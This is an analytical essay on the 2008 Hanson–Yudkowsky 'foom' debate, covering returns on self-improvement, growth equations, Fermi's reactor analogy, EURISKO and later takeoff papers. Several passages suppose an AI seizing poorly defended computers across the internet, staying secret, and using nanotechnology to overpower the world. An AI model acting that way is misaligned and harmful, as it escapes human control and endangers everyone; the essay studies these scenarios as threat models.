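# Returns on Cognitive Reinvestment in the 2008 Foom Debate and Its Sequels

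## The 2008 debate and the claim in dispute

The AI-foom debate began in 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about how fast a machine intelligence could improve itself. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a rapid rise in the capability of a single AI, over weeks or hours, driven by the AI's own work on its design. The underlying question was about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking a mind can do after using its thinking to improve itself.

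Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. In the debate, he drew mostly on the study of economic growth. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The two debated in posts and comments on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in an ebook.

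Hanson and Yudkowsky first clashed in June 2008. Hanson had forecast from past jumps in economic growth that the next great innovation would cut the world economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. Yudkowsky objected on 23 June that this ignored what the innovation was. He said Hanson would apparently predict the same rate for an AI that redesigned itself as for a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. Yudkowsky thought a doubling time of seven years was believable for the drugs. Hanson replied the same day that his figure covered whatever innovation came next, and that he was rather unsure which innovations would bring which rates.

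The main run of posts began on 12 November with a thought experiment. Hanson imagined UberTool, a company that plans to use a set of tools to improve those same tools in secret until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work, and why a self-improving AI should sound more plausible if UberTool sounds absurd. Posts followed almost daily until mid-December, with guest contributions from James Miller and Carl Shulman. In June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The ebook includes a transcript of that debate, a summary of the whole dispute by Kaj Sotala, and a technical report that Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 to state his side more formally. LessWrong, the forum to which Yudkowsky had moved his writing, also lists a further post by Hanson from 2014.

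Neither man invented the idea they were arguing over, and Yudkowsky said so when Hanson seemed to credit him with it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed humans at all such activities could design better machines than humans can. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues retell the argument, saying that those machines would find further improvements and quickly leave human intelligence far behind.

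The argument depends heavily on the word "quickly." Good's premise gives a reason to expect that each machine could improve on the last, but it doesn't specify by how much. A series of machines that gained 10%, then 1%, then 0.1%, and so on would fit the premise but never get more than about 11% beyond the start.

### What a mind can reinvest

Cognitive reinvestment means using thinking ability to produce more thinking ability, in oneself or in a successor. Yudkowsky compared it to owning a bond. An owner who spends the interest gets $10 every year, while an owner who uses it to buy more bonds also earns interest on the interest. A program acts like the second owner when it finds a better way to store and retrieve its memories, then uses the improved memory on its next problem. The return is the extra ability gained from the ability used, and the dispute was over the rate of that return for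 minds.

Several things can go into the investment. Yudkowsky distinguished resources, such as computing power and the number of trials a mind can run, from efficiency, which is how well the mind uses them. Efficiency depends on the mind's design and knowledge. Speed also matters, and he pointed out that human neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors. He saw no physical obstacle to running a brain a million times faster.

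He also insisted that these inputs cannot be substituted one for one. Ten thousand researchers working for a year cannot do what a hundred researchers do in a century, and four chimpanzees are not equivalent to one human, though a chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of a human's. So a finding about returns to more researchers need not apply to faster or better-designed ones. Hanson thought economics already accounted for all of this. In his models, bigger hardware and redesigned software were parts of a mind that someone could make, improve, buy or sell, like any other product.

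In Yudkowsky's picture, an AI might also grow without reinvestment, by breaking into poorly defended computers across the internet and multiplying its hardware in one go. He called such a windfall a resource overhang and contrasted it with resources that grow step by step as a mind reinvests. An AI could gain hardware this way even if its returns on self-improvement were poor.

### The two forecasts

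Yudkowsky gave the fullest statement of his claim late in the debate, in the post "What I Think, If Not Why" of 11 December 2008. He argued that an AI that reaches a certain point in its development becomes able to improve itself strongly and sustainably. Each improvement then leads to others until many of its abilities approach the limits of its hardware, and its capability rises enormously. He thought an AI would reach this point by the time it was slightly beyond human level and could write its own textbooks of AI theory, and probably well before then. Below that point, he expected self-improvement to stall and human programmers to have to drive further progress.

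He was less definite about speed than his reputation suggests. He thought a foom, if it happened at all, would probably be fast by human standards, because a 2 GHz processor can do about 10<sup>15</sup> sequential operations in a week and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century, and he saw nothing special about the range between those numbers. Two days earlier he had used the same figures to say that a foom would likely take less than a week or more than a century, while calling this a naive version of the story. If nobody knows how many steps the process needs, the number seems unlikely to fall within a range of only four powers of ten. The argument is weaker if there is reason to expect a number inside that range, or to expect the work to be limited by something other than a processor, such as a laboratory experiment or a chip factory.

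Yudkowsky then conceded that his core argument did not require foom to happen within a week. A foom that took two years, he wrote, would still support it. Ten days earlier, he had defined "fast" as weeks or hours "rather than years or decades", so the two-year version falls outside his own definition. Hanson objected that if people could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. That may be true, but the claim then depends on secrecy as well as on returns.

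Hanson instead told readers to watch for a transition, sometime in the next century and lasting several years, to a world growth rate roughly 100 to 1,000 times faster. This is consistent with his June forecast of an economy that doubles every week to every month. If the economy now doubles about every fifteen years, a monthly doubling is 180 times faster and a weekly one nearly 800 times. He thought the likeliest cause was emulation, the copying of particular human brains into software, and he expected the growth to spread across a whole economy of traders and suppliers, as it had after farming and industry. He gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the historical pattern would not continue. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later, milder version, in which the transition lasts roughly a decade and leaves an economy that doubles every few months or faster.

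Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the probability below 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

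### Sixty doublings

On 10 December, in "What Core Argument?", Hanson estimated how much growth a foom requires. He took the claim to be that one AI could go, within roughly a week, from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He guessed that this meant over twenty orders of magnitude of growth in capability, or sixty doublings (twenty orders of magnitude is nearer sixty-six). Capability would have to double about every three hours for the whole week. He added that hardly any AI researcher or growth economist would estimate anything like that.

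Twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right to Yudkowsky, except perhaps at the tail end, after the AI had acquired molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom. He suggested some number of years to push the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude (about seven to twenty doublings) from there to nanotechnology, then some more after that.

The gap between sixty and twenty changes what counts as a good objection. Three days earlier, Hanson had imagined twenty deep insights, each of which made an AI twice as effective. Together they would make it a million times as effective, which he wrote would be nowhere near enough. A million is six orders of magnitude, the top of the range that Yudkowsky then named, so on Yudkowsky's reading the same twenty insights would take the AI all the way to nanotechnology.

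Hanson's and Yudkowsky's figures differ partly because of the unit. Hanson was measuring total capacity to do things, something like economic product. On that measure, with about ten orders of magnitude of humans alive, an AI that can overpower the world must have roughly ten orders of magnitude more capacity than one human, and it starts far below one human. Yudkowsky named no unit, but his reasoning was about the quality of thought. He guessed that scientists lose at least three orders of magnitude of speed on the cognitive part of their work to red herrings, silly ideas and trips to the bathroom. His smaller figure also counts only the AI's growth up to nanotechnology and leaves out whatever growth it needs afterwards to conquer the world. Hanson had already questioned that later step. In an exchange about an AI that orders custom proteins by mail, he remarked on how much intelligence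 the scenario assumed, since a week-old box would have to know how to turn a few proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world. If that step is harder than Yudkowsky supposed, his figure should include much of the growth he left out.

The versions imply very different rates. Yudkowsky gave no duration for the climb from the critical point to nanotechnology, so the two middle rows below try his figures of one week and two years.

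| Version | Growth | Time | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's reading of foom | 60 doublings | one week | about 3 hours |
| Yudkowsky's climb to nanotechnology, if it takes a week | 7 to 20 doublings | one week | 8 to 25 hours |
| The same climb, if it takes two years | 7 to 20 doublings | two years | 5 to 16 weeks |
| Hanson's forecast for the world economy | no total given | open-ended | 1 week to 1 month |

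In the slowest combination, Yudkowsky's AI doubles less often than Hanson's world economy. The comparison is rough, because one column mixes quality of thought with economic output and an accelerating process would not keep to its average rate. Still, it shows that the dispute need not be mainly about speed. A reader who finds three-hour doublings ridiculous can reject the first row without rejecting the third.

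### Four questions in one

Participants in the debate often treated four separate questions as one: whether returns on reinvestment rise or fall, how fast capability grows, how suddenly the growth begins, and whether one project keeps the gains.

Yudkowsky and Hanson both eventually focused on who keeps the gains. Yudkowsky noted that most critics objected to "fast" while Hanson objected to "local", and Hanson called locality the real sticking point. The Jane Street audience voted only on this question. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the future world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Before the debate, 45 people were for the motion and 40 against; afterwards, 32 were for it and 33 against, so people mostly became less sure. Hanson narrowly won but gave the result little weight, because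 contrarians usually win such debates. A listener could also have voted with him while believing that returns rise steeply, provided that rivals share in them. Yudkowsky did not think shared gains would make humans safe, because a whole population of AIs could leave humans behind together.

Growth can be fast without being sudden. Hanson's new economy would double every few weeks, but the transition to it would take years and people could watch it happen. His figure of under 1% was for a single AI that rises without warning, so it is not his estimate of whether AI will speed up its own development. An AI could rise suddenly by seizing a network of computers, without any reinvestment.

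Fast growth and rising returns can also occur without each other. Yudkowsky described an AI whose improvements would eventually build on each other, but which needed fifty years to carry out the changes it had already devised. He said that it had stalled for practical purposes. Conversely, a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human could find each improvement harder than the last and still, for a while, outpace every human laboratory.

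In December 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed less about returns themselves than their slogans suggest. Yudkowsky granted that mind design must run into diminishing returns somewhere, but held that this does not happen on the way up to human intelligence, and that the many visible flaws in human thinking leave room to go well beyond it. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. He accepted that one improvement can speed another, and that this feedback loop could make growth accelerate if nothing counteracted it. But he said that dozens of factors usually grow together and the usual result is ordinary exponential growth, so a real foom would require a loop much stronger than everything that damps it. Neither man had a measurement of the loop's strength.

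## When reinvested gains die out, compound or explode

Yudkowsky had no measurement of the loop, so he argued from how a loop changes a growth curve. In "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff", two posts from early December 2008 in the ebook by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he described the general change as replacing y = f(t) with dy/dt = f(y), which makes growth depend on accumulated output instead of elapsed time. In his bond example, an owner who spends the interest has received y = mt after t years, where m is the yearly payment. If the owner reinvests the interest, dy/dt = my, where m is now the interest rate, and the sum grows exponentially, as e<sup>mt</sup>.

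In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post of 5 December, Yudkowsky imagined a friend on $100,000 a year who buys a single $10,000 bond and spends the $500 coupon every year. The friend's total earnings after t years rise from $100,000t to $100,500t, which is still linear growth. If the friend instead holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, the holding grows by 4% a year for as long as the habit lasts. Yudkowsky's test for a real loop was to give the investor an extra $10,000 and see whether their earning power rises afterwards. A loop can pass this test and still be very weak, as when someone invests a thousandth of their income.

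### Fermi's pile and the compiler

A cycle, in Yudkowsky's usage, is a repeatable process whose output becomes its next input. His main example, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (24 November 2008), was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built layer by layer in a squash court at the University of Chicago. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 in place, his team withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod in steps. The radiation rose and then levelled off after each early step. At 3:25 p.m. they pulled the rod out another twelve inches, and this time the radiation kept climbing. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every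 two minutes, and Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes.

One fission causes on average k more, then k<sup>2</sup>, then k<sup>3</sup>. If k is below 1, the chain dies out after an average total of 1/(1 − k) fissions, or about 1,667 at k = 0.9994. At k = 1.0006 the sum has no limit, and Fermi's reaction doubled fourteen times in 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold. Yudkowsky's point was that a tiny change in k separates two quite different kinds of behaviour.

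The chain of 1,667 also shows that a process can produce a large total before it dies out. The radiation levelled off in the early steps because the pile was multiplying a steady trickle of stray neutrons by a fixed factor. By analogy, an AI with k = 0.9 would turn each improvement from its programmers into ten, then stop improving until the programmers supplied another.

Growth compounds when k is above 1, but its speed also depends on the length of a cycle. At k = 1.0006 a doubling takes about 1,155 cycles, so a two-minute doubling implies cycles of roughly a tenth of a second on average. The average is that long because some neutrons appear only after a delay, as fission products decay. If each cycle had taken a thousandth of a second, the same k would have doubled the reaction in just over a second.

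Yudkowsky called the analogy with AI inexact because nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice. Each improvement has to be new, and k is at best an average that an observer might see from a distance. A commenter named Tyrrell thought Hanson was the better match for Fermi because Hanson, unlike Yudkowsky, was predicting from established theory. Another commenter replied that Hanson was only fitting a rough trend to a few historical events, but agreed that Yudkowsky did not yet have a model that could quantify his prediction.

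Yudkowsky gave one worked example with k below 1. An optimizing compiler translates programs into machine code and makes them run faster. A programmer can write the compiler in the language it compiles and run it on itself, but this usually speeds it up only once, because the faster compiler still applies the same rules and produces the same code. Yudkowsky imagined a compiler with more possible optimizations than it has time to try. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster. It can then get through 20% more of the search in the same time, so the second version is 24% faster than the original, the third is 24.8% faster, and the total speedup approaches 25%. The gains of 20%, 4% and 0.8% form a geometric series with ratio k = 0.2, which sums to 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25. He granted that it was unrealistic for gains to scale so neatly with speed.

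In "Hard Takeoff," Yudkowsky added that k can rise without any advance in design, just as physicists can push a nuclear pile past the threshold by adding more uranium. An AI that seized ten thousand times as much computing power might work on itself only ten times faster, but every later improvement would then run on all the new hardware and would be more likely to lead to others.

### The argument for "flatline or foom"

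Yudkowsky's central claim was that a self-improving AI should either stall or take off, with very little in between. The two December posts give roughly these premises:

1. Natural selection improved brains at a steady or slightly accelerating pace, although its own way of searching hardly changed.
2. Human brains then stayed much the same for some ten thousand years, and produced knowledge and technology at an exponential pace or faster.
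3. An AI that rewrites its own thinking routines would feed the end product of this chain back into its beginning. Neither evolution nor human culture did that.
4. Feedback of this kind magnifies any unevenness in the chain. The process runs down if improvements yield too few further improvements, and runs away if they yield enough.
5. For growth at a pace that humans could follow, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, and nothing in the record suggests that they do.

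Premise 1 does more of the work than it seems to. Suppose that a mind of fixed ability would improve a design in proportion to the total thinking it has done. If the mind runs on the improved design, its total thinking grows in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth. If the fixed mind's progress would have accelerated, say as the square of total thinking, the reinvested version reaches infinity in a finite time. So if "linear or accelerating" also describes an AI's search for better designs, exponential or explosive growth follows. If progress would have slowed, say as the square root of total thinking, reinvestment gives ability that rises in a straight line. (Yudkowsky said in a comment that sublinear returns would make the recursive version slower than the original. In this example it is faster in the long run.)

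The weak point is the step from evolution to an AI. Yudkowsky acknowledged the loophole that returns might diminish for a search guided by insight even though they had not for blind evolution. In a postscript, he also took back part of premise 2, saying that goods and resources had clearly grown exponentially but that he was not sure humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all of prior history.

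### Two meanings of diminishing returns

In a simple model of the cases between stalling and taking off, an AI's ability, I, starts at 1 and grows at the rate dI/dt = I<sup>p</sup>. The growth exponent, p, sets how strongly the growth rate depends on current ability.

| p | I at t = 1 | I at t = 10 | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36 | 1.41 times as long as the last |
| 1 | 2.7 | about 22,000 | as long as the last |
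| 1.5 | 4 | none: I is infinite at t = 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last |

The top row is a counterexample to "flatline or foom". With p = 0.5, returns diminish in the sense that each doubling takes longer than the one before, yet the AI gains 1.25 in the first unit of time, 1.75 in the second and 2.25 in the third. No value of p makes growth stop. Even at p = −1, ability reaches 4.6 by t = 10 and keeps rising. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that diminishing returns alone cannot halt growth in the standard economic models either, but only because those models use a power law. A ceiling has to come from something else, such as the limits of the hardware or of the training data.

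"Diminishing returns" can mean that the total gain is bounded, as with k below 1, or that growth is unbounded but slower than exponential, as with p below 1. The 2008 argument shifts between these two meanings. Yudkowsky's examples of failure, the compiler and the 1980s program EURISKO, ran out of improvements and stopped. But he needed to rule out a gradual takeoff, which only requires p to be near or below 1. The nuclear pile's sharp threshold is no reason to think that p = 0.8 is unlikely.

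Some of his critics make the opposite mistake. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a later essay, reasonably argues that improving an AI will probably take more effort as the AI gets better, and infers that the feedback loop might converge. Rising effort is enough to slow growth, but growth converges on a limit only if the effort needed becomes infinite at some finite level of ability, as it does when the compiler approaches 25%.

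### How narrow is the keyhole?

Phil Goetz, a commenter who had worked on AI software for the US defence research agency DARPA, challenged premise 5 most forcefully. He argued that knowledge feeds on itself only when it spreads into new fields. Within one field, such as curing cancer, steady progress takes exponentially growing resources, so results rise only as the logarithm of the resources spent. An AI that kept studying its own design would be working in one field.

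If Goetz was right, reinvestment hardly matters. Suppose ability is the logarithm of total thinking and starts at 1. A mind that never upgrades itself reaches 6.9 after 1,000 units of time. One that runs on all its own improvements reaches about 9.0, so its growth neither stops nor explodes. Goetz was generalising from human science and Yudkowsky from evolution, and neither showed that his case was the better guide to an AI that redesigns itself. Yudkowsky replied that history nearly ruled out a logarithmic law, and asked what other obstacle there could be that an AI would not simply remove. He thought human growth was slowed mostly by bureaucracy and bad incentives. Goetz answered that societies and governments expand until they are as complex as they can manage, and that an AI would too, so its problems would grow along with its abilities.

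Yudkowsky had written that no mathematics could quantitatively predict the course of a takeoff, because of all the jumps and bottlenecks along the way. Goetz also asked how, in that case, Yudkowsky could allow for a foom that took an hour or a day but rule out one that took six months.

Yudkowsky answered that predicting an exact outcome is a different problem from estimating how narrow a target it would have to hit. An astronomer may be unable to say exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go but still be able to estimate the size of the "keyhole" in space that it must pass through to hit Earth. He argued that speeds humans can follow are a small part of all possible speeds, much as liveable temperatures are rare in the universe, and that nearly all other speeds are far too slow or far too fast.

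That is a good answer if an AI's speed could fall anywhere in the range. Goetz replied that it could not, because an AI starts on a human timescale. People do all the early work on it, possibly for many years, and it then depends for some time on a human economy for its parts.

The starting pace matters a great deal, even if returns are strong enough for an explosion. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) model improvements that arrive at random, and more often as ability rises. In their model, an explosion is certain if p is above 1 and impossible otherwise, and chance affects only the date. They also show that if p is uncertain and could lie just above 1, the chance of waiting longer than a time t falls only as 1/t. Long waits are then so common that the average wait is infinite, even though the explosion is certain.

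This is easier to see in a version without the randomness. Suppose an AI's ability is doubling once a year when the loop closes, and p is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. The explosion comes after 1.4 years at the earliest. There is a 50% chance that it takes more than 2.9 years, and about a one in seven chance that it takes more than ten. A takeoff can therefore last for years without fine tuning. If ability is doubling once a day at the start, these times are in days instead of years. The width of the keyhole depends mostly on the starting rate, and the 2008 argument contains no estimate of that rate.

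Growth curves for p just below 1 and just above 1 can also look much alike for a long time. After twenty doublings, a millionfold increase, the doubling time is twice as long if p = 0.95 and half as long if p = 1.05. The two curves become qualitatively different only much later.

### When cycles have a minimum length

All these equations treat improvement as continuous. Ord objects that AI systems improve in rounds, and calls the length of a round the generation time. Suppose each round adds the square of current ability. In the continuous version, ability starts at 1 and becomes infinite at t = 1. With rounds of fixed length 1, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, and it remains finite after every round. Li and colleagues likewise find that any fixed delay in the loop prevents an explosion in their model.

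Ability can become infinite only if the rounds of improvement shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. If they do, a gain of one unit of ability per round is enough. Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds could shrink that far. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, a better training method takes months, and a better scaffold (the software around a model) can take seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI better, so he expects their gains to run out if nothing else changes. If rounds have a minimum length and each one multiplies ability by a fixed amount, growth speeds up for a while, settles into a fast exponential and then levels off.

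This removes the infinity, which Yudkowsky had not claimed. He said that he did not mean his equations literally and that physical law would impose limits. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a curve to reach infinity. In 1960, as Li and colleagues recount, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted an explosive curve to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues wrote a month before that date, when the population was still finite. A process can still be a foom without reaching infinity. Five rounds took the example above from 1 to over three million, which would take two and a half years with six-month rounds and less than a week with one-day rounds.

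### What the equations leave out

Hanson objected to how Yudkowsky chose what went into the loop. In reply to *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he wrote that "recursive" could mean either accelerating or forming a circle of factors that each encourage the next. In the first sense, nobody yet knows whether a self-improving AI would be recursive. In the second, nobody knows whether the circle would accelerate, since some such circles do not. He also called Yudkowsky's model "extremely stark" and said it left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include.

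Omitting one factor from the equation for I can change the result greatly. Suppose the rate of progress is I<sup>0.5</sup> times E<sup>0.5</sup>, so that it depends equally on the researcher's ability (I) and the supply of experiments (E). If the supply of experiments grows in proportion to ability, p is 1 and ability reaches 22,000 by t = 10. If the supply is fixed, p is 0.5 and ability reaches 36. A modeller who includes only the factors that reinforce each other will get the larger number.

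Yudkowsky replied that by recursion he meant only the change from y = f(t) to dy/dt = f(y), not either of Hanson's definitions. He added that most AIs with such a loop would still not take off. In a later post, *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson granted that an AI able to redesign minds would be something new. But he argued that many dozens of factors in growth had come and gone over the last few million years, and only three times had overall growth suddenly sped up and stayed fast. He concluded that one more factor was unlikely to cause a foom unless there was reason to think it belonged to a special class. Yudkowsky believed there was, and compared extrapolating from history without the new loop to extrapolating a bird's flight beyond the atmosphere.

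A March 2013 essay on LessWrong tried to supply the missing growth rate. It ranked possible improvements by how much they help for the work they take, then grouped them into tiers that each double the quality of an AI's software. If each tier takes twice as much work as the last, growth is exponential. Growth is slower if the work more than doubles and faster if it less than doubles. The essay took exponential growth as its best guess and estimated the speed with an example. If an AI matches the world's community of AI researchers in 2080, after 80 years of research, it adds one year's worth of progress to the 80 years' worth already made. That is growth of 1.25% a year, at which the software's quality takes more than fifty years to double.

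That would be a very soft takeoff, but it assumes that the AI's hardware stays the same. In the author's model, doubling the hardware doubles the AI's speed, so with a thousand times the hardware, the same AI on the same curve would double the quality of its software in about three weeks.

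## Recursion: improving the process that makes improvements

The growth equations so far assume that an AI's gains feed into the process that produces its next gains. Yudkowsky thought this had almost never happened before. This lack of precedent was his main reason for refusing to forecast AI from past growth. He made the argument on 23 June 2008 in "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", a post in his ebook with Hanson.

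The post starts from optimization power, his term for a process's ability to hit small targets in a large space of possible designs or outcomes. Shuffling the parts of a car at random would almost never produce anything that drives, so a process that reliably produces cars has a lot of optimization power. Natural selection has it too, since it produces organisms that replicate far better than random strings of DNA would.

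Yudkowsky then distinguished the object level, the things a process designs, from the meta level, the process that designs them. In evolution, cats, butterflies and dinosaurs are on the object level, and mutation, reproduction and selection are on the meta level. He called a meta level protected if nothing that happens on the object level changes it. The evolution of a better cat makes other adaptations possible, but selection works as before. A cat's brain also does some optimizing, but what the cat learns dies with it. In his view, science has a protected meta level too. Each discovery makes others possible, but the brains that make them have the same parts as the first farmers' brains.

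He allowed a few exceptions. Cells, DNA and sex changed how natural selection works, and writing and science changed how people think. By a programmer's standards these were simple ideas, and their effect on the brain was shallow. As an illustration, he suggested that chimpanzees wouldn't get far if told to test their ideas by experiment. But he wrote that each change began a new epoch in which everything went faster. An AI that could redesign itself down to its machine code would go much further, because it could change every part of the system doing the designing, leaving only the laws of physics fixed.

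Yudkowsky objected to graphs of growth against time because time isn't always a good proxy for work. While the meta level is protected, an optimizer does about the same amount of work every year, so years can stand in for work until the work starts producing a better optimizer. He wanted to plot optimized product against optimization power instead. That graph might keep its old shape when an AI starts to improve itself, even as the graph against time changes completely.

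Nobody has measured the first axis of the graph Yudkowsky preferred. In November 2008 he split the speed of an optimizing process into three parts: how good the nearby designs are, how many resources the search has, and how efficiently it turns resources into search. He guessed, without doing the mathematics, that evolution speeds up only logarithmically with population size, up to a maximum. Each of the three parts could vary from one epoch to the next, so his preferred graph has more unknowns than the one he rejected.

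### Hanson's test against history

Hanson replied the same day, in "Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism". He read Yudkowsky as claiming that the size of a speed-up depends mainly on how deep in the process the innovation lies, and he derived a ranking that could be checked against history. New optimizers, such as natural selection or human culture, should bring the largest jumps in growth. Changes to an existing optimizer, such as sex or writing, should bring much smaller jumps, and object-level inventions should bring the smallest.

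The fossil record did not fit well. Hanson used a list of its five most dramatic events: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), filament-shaped bacteria (3.5), complex single-celled organisms (1.8), sexual reproduction among these (1.1), and animals (0.6). Perhaps two of the five were changes to an existing optimizer, and none was a new one. The start of human culture was nowhere near as noticeable there as any of these events. He admitted that the record was too poor to expect a close match.

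Hanson had better data on the human past. The arrival of humans, farming and industry had each raised the growth rate by a similar factor, although Yudkowsky's theory implied that the first increase should be far larger than the others. Hanson also doubted that writing explained the rise of farming or that scientific thinking explained the rise of industry. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for crops. He thought people took up farming once they had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had come and gone in many societies without much effect, and he guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large, dense economy could support. He also pointed out that being able to change one's own meta level does not mean knowing how to change it usefully.

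Yudkowsky felt "a bit overinterpreted". It had not occurred to him to count farming as a major innovation. On reflection, he thought it mattered to optimization because it supported perhaps a hundred times as many people, and later the cities and specialists that produced writing. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect a future meta-level change to cause a speed-up if past speed-ups had no particular connection to such changes.

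Yudkowsky answered five months later in "Observing Optimization", where he questioned whether "capability growth rate" was the right thing to measure. If a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy, it can replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves, because the supply of prey has not grown. Better weapons can likewise shrink a human population. He would instead look at how quickly new adaptations replace old ones when conditions change, or at how much genetic information a species can maintain against mutation. Sex ought to raise both, but it was far from obvious how either would show up in fossils. He also wasn't sure whether sex should lead to more new species or fewer.

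In a companion post of the same day, Yudkowsky denied holding anything as simple as meta-level determinism. He argued that meta-level changes are rare, so most of the historical record must consist of object-level innovations leading to others, some of them huge. Between the first sexual animals and the first humans, he saw little change on the meta level. He also had trouble classifying some cases, calling it "a matter of taste" whether cells counted as a meta-level change and remarking, when he came to DNA, that his abstractions were already breaking down. He wrote that his thesis was closer to asking readers to imagine what would happen with recursion, given what history had produced without it. Hanson agreed that meta-level innovations may well be larger on average, but thought that other factors, such as how much new territory an innovation opens up, also predicted its effect.

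Yudkowsky's reply weakens Hanson's test, but it also weakens the support that history can give Yudkowsky's own view. Hanson said he hoped Yudkowsky had other data to connect his abstractions to. Yudkowsky answered that this depended on how heavily he relied on them, and that he used the theory only for easy questions, such as whether the growth curves fall in the narrow range that would permit a gradual takeoff. That question was not easy, and it was one of the main points in dispute. Less than two weeks later, he used the pace of brain evolution to argue that the curves don't fall in that range.

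### A program that rewrote its own rules

As of 2008, the best real example of an unprotected meta level was EURISKO, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which proposed new heuristics or changed old ones, including the ones that did the changing. For example, it began with a rule to investigate extreme cases and moved on to a rule to investigate cases close to the extremes. Lenat said that most of the conceptual work went into finding a way to write the rules so that they could modify one another without usually breaking. EURISKO designed computer chips, and it designed fleets for the space war game Traveller so well that it became champion without ever having played a human.

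Yudkowsky called Lenat's program EURISKO more recursive, in an important sense, than either humans or natural selection. It stalled anyway, even though Lenat helped by pruning its heuristics. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the closed loop, which was supposed to set AI apart from all earlier history, was therefore not enough for takeoff. He explained that EURISKO started far below human intelligence, made changes either blindly or by simple rules, and lacked the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search.

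Hanson complained that this ignored Lenat's own explanation, which Hanson found quite plausible and which had led Lenat to spend the following decades on Cyc, a project to enter a vast stock of everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. On either account, EURISKO could reach its own meta level but lacked the knowledge to do much there, much as Hanson had warned in June. The word "recursive" describes what a system can change, but not how well it can choose its changes.

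### The computer mouse

Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of building better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought no real project had come closer to his imaginary UberTool company. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it dispersed after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that such tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

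Yudkowsky replied that a mouse "isn't recursive enough". He arranged the causes of an invention in five levels. The root is whatever designed the mind, which for humans is evolution. The next levels are the mind's own algorithms, its knowledge of how to investigate things (such as scientific method), its ordinary knowledge, and the problem at hand. Changes nearer the root have wider effects, and a mouse changes nothing near the root. He wrote that it would have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

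Yudkowsky had suggested that a computer might give people a 10% advantage, and Hanson asked whether he really thought an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one in the 1950s. Yudkowsky said he meant only the part of the gain that people could reinvest in making better tools. If Engelbart expected easier editing to make a writer 20% more productive, but overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work of writing lay in struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%, because the computer doesn't help with the hidden mental work of thinking up good sentences and arguments. A small team also loses most of its gain because it produces little of the technical progress it uses. If it produces only 1%, making its own people 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%.

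That second calculation is close to Hanson's explanation, since in both, most of the useful ideas come from outside the team. Yudkowsky thought an AI could escape this problem if it automated more and more of the thinking that the outside world now does, but Hanson disagreed. He did not see why only changes to mental architecture should be called "recursive", since many earlier innovations had also let people deliberately change something they previously had to take as given.

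### Researchers who run on their own chips

Computers that help to design computers are a harder case, because the product plainly feeds back into the process. The commenter Tim Tyler argued that this already made Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, recursive. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky proposed checking this by imagining that the chipmaker Intel had to do all its work on computers from 1998, or received sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that the doubling time would lengthen from eighteen months to nineteen with the older computers and shorten to seventeen with the newer ones, so the loop was weak. Tyler objected that this left out most of the loop, because chips also help the people elsewhere who write the software and build the equipment that Intel uses.

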